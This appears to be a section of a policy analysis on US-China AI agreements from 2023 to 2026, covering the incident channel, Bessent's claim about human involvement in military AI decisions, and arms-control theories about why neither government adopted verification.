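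Christopher LaRoche made a related argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as EconoTimes reports. He pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, but warned that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to send a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A telephone line would still be better than none, because officials could ask what had happened.

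### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent expected the November exchange to cover incident alerts, checks on advanced models before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed none of these. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

The promise to meet should have been the easiest part of the September agreement for outsiders to check. But it is unclear whether officials held the exchange around the Shenzhen summit or later that month, and who attended if they did. After the Geneva meeting, both governments published summaries and lists of the agencies present. The September texts also do not define an "exchange", so both governments could count the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen as one.

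### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

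The only joint text that day was the declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin. Its four points, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. It contains nothing on AI. The promise of a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks was a change for China, which has long resisted formal nuclear discussions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. But Reuters noted that the leaders gave no time frame.

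The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence. In May, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had proposed that the United States and China extend their agreement on human control to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Putin was present, so Trump and Xi could have tried to extend it to Russia, the country that has objected most openly to such language. The three governments have not explained why the declaration left the sentence out.

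Bessent made the claim about military decisions in a CNBC interview the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

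These versions would permit different things. A patrolling drone that selected and attacked a vehicle without human approval would break a rule covering "any military decisions", but probably not one about launching a "major military operation". The second version would also allow a general to approve an offensive and let software choose every target.

Bessent's rule is broader than the Lima sentence because it also covers conventional war. But it requires less human oversight, since people need only be "involved", not in control, and a technician who switches a system on is involved in what it does next.

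Neither government published the rule. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account contained a broader principle, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

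In Lima, both governments published almost the same sentence, but the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions rests on televised remarks by one American official, Bessent. He may have described the conversation accurately, and China's general principle is compatible with his account. But if a Chinese spokesman denied that Xi had agreed to any rule about military operations, nothing in China's published wording would contradict the denial.

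### The five parts of a verifiable commitment

The table compares the 2026 agreements with the five parts of a commitment that another government can check.

| | Dialogue (May) | November exchange (September) | Incident channel (September) | Military decisions (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined obligation | To hold talks, with no date | To hold one exchange by a set month | To create a line, with no rule on when to use it | None in writing |
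| Sign of breach | None without a deadline | No meeting by the end of November | No line, or silence after a serious incident | An attack with no human involved |
| Source of information | Public announcements | Public announcements and the other side's attendance | The victim's own records, if the damage crosses the border | Mainly intelligence |
| Judge | None named | None named | None named | None named |
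| Agreed response | None | None | None | None |

The November exchange comes closest to being verifiable, because each government knows whether its own officials met the other's. But like the Woodside promise, it covers only whether they meet.

The military understanding is the hardest for either side to verify, although it would matter most if both kept it. After an attack, investigators might recover a drone and study its software, but they could not easily learn whether an officer hundreds of kilometres away had approved the target, and the attacker could always say that one had.

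### Confidence-building without verification

Lonergan counts the September measures as confidence-building, not arms control. On 6 November, two weeks before Shenzhen, Lonergan argued that both countries face the same trade-off, because they are competing hard but also fear accidents. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". A dialogue and a warning line let them reduce the risk of accidents without giving up the competition.

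This fits the September agreement well, because a warning line can be useful without inspectors as long as somebody answers it. It does not fit the rule that Bessent announced afterwards. A ban on launching major operations without a human would limit what each side's forces may do, and neither side could rely on that limit without checking that the other complies.

Bessent comes closest to disagreeing with Lonergan. He called the Shenzhen understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and told CNBC that competition between the two countries would not affect it. According to Reuters, he also spoke of "other safeguards", but the remarks it quotes do not describe any. His confidence therefore depends on both governments wanting to keep humans involved anyway. They may want that today, but a commander losing a war to faster machines might not.

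Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends beginning with technical exchanges on narrowly defined risks and leaving "red lines" until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Trump and Xi followed the opposite order, apparently drawing a red line around military operations before their officials had published even a definition of an incident.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". According to Prokerala's *Former NSA Sullivan says Shenzhen summit delivered no practical gains for US* (2026), Sullivan said on CNN that the meeting with Putin in Shenzhen had produced no practical results, though he thought it made sense to bring China into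 discussions of nuclear risk.

Wang's hope depends on whether the officials keep meeting. IAPS found that Washington and Beijing have sustained such dialogues when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides saw some practical value in attending. The subject of the September agreement, "risks and benefits", is broad, and neither government's text sets a date for any exchange after November 2026.

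## Why none of the three statements included verification

By December 2026, three years after Woodside, the United States and China still had no agreed way to check each other's conduct on AI. There are five common explanations: the statements were only first steps, the Biden administration ran out of time, China distrusts transparency, the United States would not risk its lead, or AI is too hard to check. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what the two governments would do next, so later events help distinguish them.

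### First steps and a short calendar

The Woodside and Geneva meetings produced no defined commitment that could be verified. Defenders of the talks consider this normal. Sullivan writes that the rules and procedures of nuclear arms control took years to devise, and that AI diplomacy is at "the opening stages of something similar in ambition".

The timing supports this view. Biden had just under a year between Woodside and the 2024 election, and negotiating the Lima sentence alone took about that long. A Chinese official could also reasonably have doubted that the next president would honour an inspection agreement.

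Governments can develop ways to verify a commitment before they make it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Biden and Xi could have set up a similar group on AI. Two decades would be far too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial ones.

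### China's reasons for opacity

Chinese officials have explained their secrecy most fully when discussing nuclear weapons. Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called China the most transparent nuclear power on doctrine because it promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, 2020). But he said its small force needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about numbers to remain an effective deterrent. Given the much larger American arsenal, American missile defences and US plans to station intermediate-range missiles near China, he said, nobody could expect China to be "both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers".

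Suppose a country has 200 warheads, an enemy's first strike would destroy 95 percent of those it has located, and the enemy's missile defences would stop half of the warheads fired back. If the enemy has located all 200, ten survive and five get through. If it has missed 40, then 48 survive and 24 get through. Publishing the total would not reveal where the missing 40 were, but the enemy would know to keep looking. A country with 1,550 warheads would still have about 78 left after the same strike even if the enemy had located every one, so it can be more open.

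Chinese writers have made the same argument more generally. Beijing Review (2012), a state-run magazine, argued that openness helps strong countries deter their enemies but leaves weaker ones "even more vulnerable". When Washington wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang compared China's estimated 290 warheads with American and Russian stockpiles of 3,800 and 4,350. This argument weakens as China's arsenal grows.

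China's State Council Information Office says in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that each country should practise transparency voluntarily, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* adds that Beijing considers preventing crises more important than managing them. American requests for guardrails can therefore look hypocritical to Chinese officials, who blame Washington for creating the crises.

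In the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Liu Chong recommends measures based on principles, which the two countries could adjust as the balance of power changes. The Lima statement fits this preference because the presidents stated a principle but no procedure. Detailed limits with inspections would be harder for a rising power to revise.

China does accept inspections in some settings. By the end of 2024, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office. China also supports adding a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile launches. But the chemical inspectors work for an international body, under rules that apply to every member, and mostly visit factories,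 which is very different from what letting American officials into a Chinese command post would be.

### The American lead

The equivalent explanation for the American side is that Washington had a lead to protect. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that, before Geneva, American officials had ruled out technical collaboration. The officials did not mention verification, but the two countries could hardly design checks on AI without some technical collaboration. Their engineers would have to agree on how to count computing power and examine the same measuring devices.

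The Chinese delegation complained about export controls and proposed joint research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). American officials opposed such projects because China's armed forces might benefit, which was also why they restricted chip sales.

Daley explains why the leading country might refuse even a modest exchange of warnings about large training runs. The exchange suits both countries if they expect the competition to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. But a country that thinks its lead could become permanent would lose part of its advantage by announcing its next run, while the country behind might welcome the warning.

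Many American policymakers see the competition in these terms. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Times that there was "almost no support" among them for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw "a winner-takes-all race". Within days, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue, so this attitude did not prevent talks, but it may still have limited what American officials could offer in them.

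### Sullivan's case that AI is harder to check

In January 2026 Sullivan argued that AI needs "more innovative approaches than arms control". His first point was about verification. Missiles and warheads have signatures that sensors can detect, but algorithms don't, and even someone with a copy of an algorithm could not easily work out everything it could do.

Sullivan's second point is that civilian and military AI are hard to separate. International inspectors have long policed the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but the same AI model can advance scientific research and help an army kill people. Competing private companies also build most American AI, so Washington would be making promises about work it does not run. Some of the dangers come from terrorists or from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and an agreement between two governments would not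 directly restrain either. Finally, experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

This argument is stronger for a model's abilities than for the chips and electricity used to train it, which inspectors can count and measure. It also leaves open how much certainty a government needs. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

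### Coe and Vaynman's theory

A theory by the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman connects Chinese secrecy with American caution. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they ask why rivals pay for arms races when an agreement could give them the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, because a state could let inspectors go wherever they needed to. They conclude that monitoring strong enough to reassure one side may reveal enough about the other to endanger it.

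In their model, state A wants an agreement that stops state B from arming. If B tries to arm in secret, it succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it does not succeed, A detects the attempt with probability τ. The attempt costs B an amount k. Success would bring it a gain of G, compared with being caught and punished. S is the value that the agreement saves, and the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, B can be trusted to comply if:

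(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B should expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it should expect to gain. With the illustrative values λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 60, A must be able to detect at least 44 percent of attempts. If a more decisive weapon raises G to 100, the minimum rises to 89 percent.

Meeting this minimum level of detection can put B at risk. Inspectors who can find 89 percent of violations may also learn where B is weak, and at some point A would gain more by using that knowledge against B than by keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if A needs no more openness than B can safely allow. If A can already see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two sides can agree without inspectors.

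Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or air forces, which inspectors would have had to check. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", a fear much like the one expressed in Beijing Review about 80 years later.

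Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Americans devised a missile-factory sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had by then decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

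Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes that both governments would like an agreement if they could monitor it safely. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle, and that today they are not. The theory can explain how the need for monitoring would have obstructed a limit on AI, but it does not show whether Biden or Xi wanted one.

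### How the theory applies to AI models and nuclear command

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have examined how the technology itself changes this trade-off, using two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see. Daley illustrates their argument with missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so verifying a ban on biological weapons would require close inspection of factories where companies may have valuable trade secrets to protect.

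Advanced AI models share many of the fermenter's problems. The same chips can serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how the developer organises its work and how quickly the country could mobilise computing power. In China's case, an inspection could reveal a shortage of chips. But a large computing cluster is easier to find than a fermenter, so Daley places AI between the two examples.

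Daley's proposed remedy resembles the sensor at the missile factory. Monitors would receive only the information needed to judge compliance, and the host could check what they collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this would work for a whole computing cluster against a hostile government. AI also makes the problem harder, since future software might extract secrets from records that look harmless today. A host that feared this would release less, so the other side would be less certain and ask for more. The two could end up further from agreement even though their monitoring tools had improved.

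A nuclear launch console is hard to mistake for civilian equipment, and inspecting one would expose few commercial secrets. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a launch procedure needs a person, and what they learned from an inspection might help an enemy prevent retaliation.

The closest case Coe and Vaynman describe is Iraq in the 1990s. The security office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so opening it to inspectors would have helped people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, though it no longer had any. Similarly, if China refused to open a command post, this would not show that software controlled its missiles.

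The temptation to cheat probably differs as well. A secret lead in AI could be very valuable, so G might be large. But in Lima, Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. If G falls below 10 in the example above, B can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating, so it complies without any monitoring. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside because no agreement would be necessary. It may still describe Lima, where each president could accept an unverified sentence if he expected the other to keep humans in control anyway.

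That expectation could change in a crisis. A country that feared a first strike would have more reason to automate retaliation and to keep inspectors away from its command system. Fu described this kind of fear in 2020, but nothing he said suggests that China plans to automate a launch.

### Whether either government proposed a check

Neither government's published accounts of the Woodside, Geneva or Lima meetings mention a proposal to exchange data, inspect facilities or check conduct in any other way. The closest American proposal, made in separate nuclear talks in November 2023, was for notices of missile launches.

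On 6 June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks, the US ambassador for cyberspace, Nathaniel Fick, spoke about continuing the AI dialogue. According to China-US Focus, one possible subject was how each country aligns its most advanced systems with human values. Discussing this would have given both governments useful information but no way to confirm it. The same article, published five months before the Lima meeting, warned that parallel statements would be difficult to verify and enforce.

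Negotiators may have raised verification without the public record showing it. Sullivan and Wang Yi negotiated the Lima sentence largely in private, and either could have proposed a check that the other rejected. But there is no known refusal, so claims that Beijing or Washington blocked verification of the AI statements are inferences from their general attitudes.

### What each explanation predicts

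| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Later meetings would add definitions and checks | The governments had published neither by December 2026 |
| Lack of time | A longer mandate would bring more substance | Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, without checks |
| American lead | Checks would be easier where the lead was not at stake | Lima did not threaten the lead but had no checks |
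| Technical difficulty | The governments would adopt easy measures first | They adopted none in 2023–2024 and agreed on an incident channel in 2026 |
| Distrust | Even notifications would stall | China did not take up launch notices in 2023–2024 but accepted the incident channel in 2026 |

Calling the statements first steps is accurate, but it does not explain why the next steps never came. The targeting pledge that Clinton and Jiang announced in 1998 is a discouraging precedent. The two governments have never added a way to check it, although China's 2025 white paper still lists it among the country's contributions to arms control.

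Lack of time explains somewhat more. Trump had been in office for more than 22 months by December 2026, compared with the 14 months between Woodside and Biden's departure. The incident channel goes further than anything agreed in Geneva, as expected if lack of time was an obstacle. But Trump and Xi reached all their understandings on AI in the last seven of those months, after a long period without talks, so the extra time alone was not enough. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so this test is incomplete. Biden's shortage of time was partly his own choice, since he had been president for almost three years before Woodside.

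The American lead helps explain why the Geneva talks were limited, but not why the Lima statement lacked verification. The United States already had a stricter policy on human control, and the two governments could have exchanged written descriptions of their launch rules without discussing chips or commercial models. Secrecy about nuclear command is a more likely obstacle to verifying the Lima statement. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel while the export controls were still in place, so the controls did not prevent every form of cooperation.

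Technical difficulty explains why Biden and Xi could not have verified a limit on AI training in 2024, but it does little to explain why the statements left out definitions, exchanges of test methods and incident notices, none of which needed new equipment. In the nuclear talks, China did not take up launch notices or hotlines with the United States either, though both use old technology. Something besides the difficulty of checking AI was therefore holding the two governments back.

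Distrust best fits the events of 2023 and 2024, but in a narrow sense. China seems to have objected to a standing obligation to Washington while the two countries were in dispute over Taiwan. It was evidently willing to give notice of launches, since it already had a notification agreement with Russia and, in September 2024, two months after suspending the nuclear talks, it notified other countries before launching an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

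The limits American officials set on the Geneva talks suggest that they were distrustful too. Each government had reason to fear that the other would misuse what it learned, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. But that fear cannot explain the lack of agreed definitions, because they could have defined "advanced AI systems" or "human control" without revealing any secrets.
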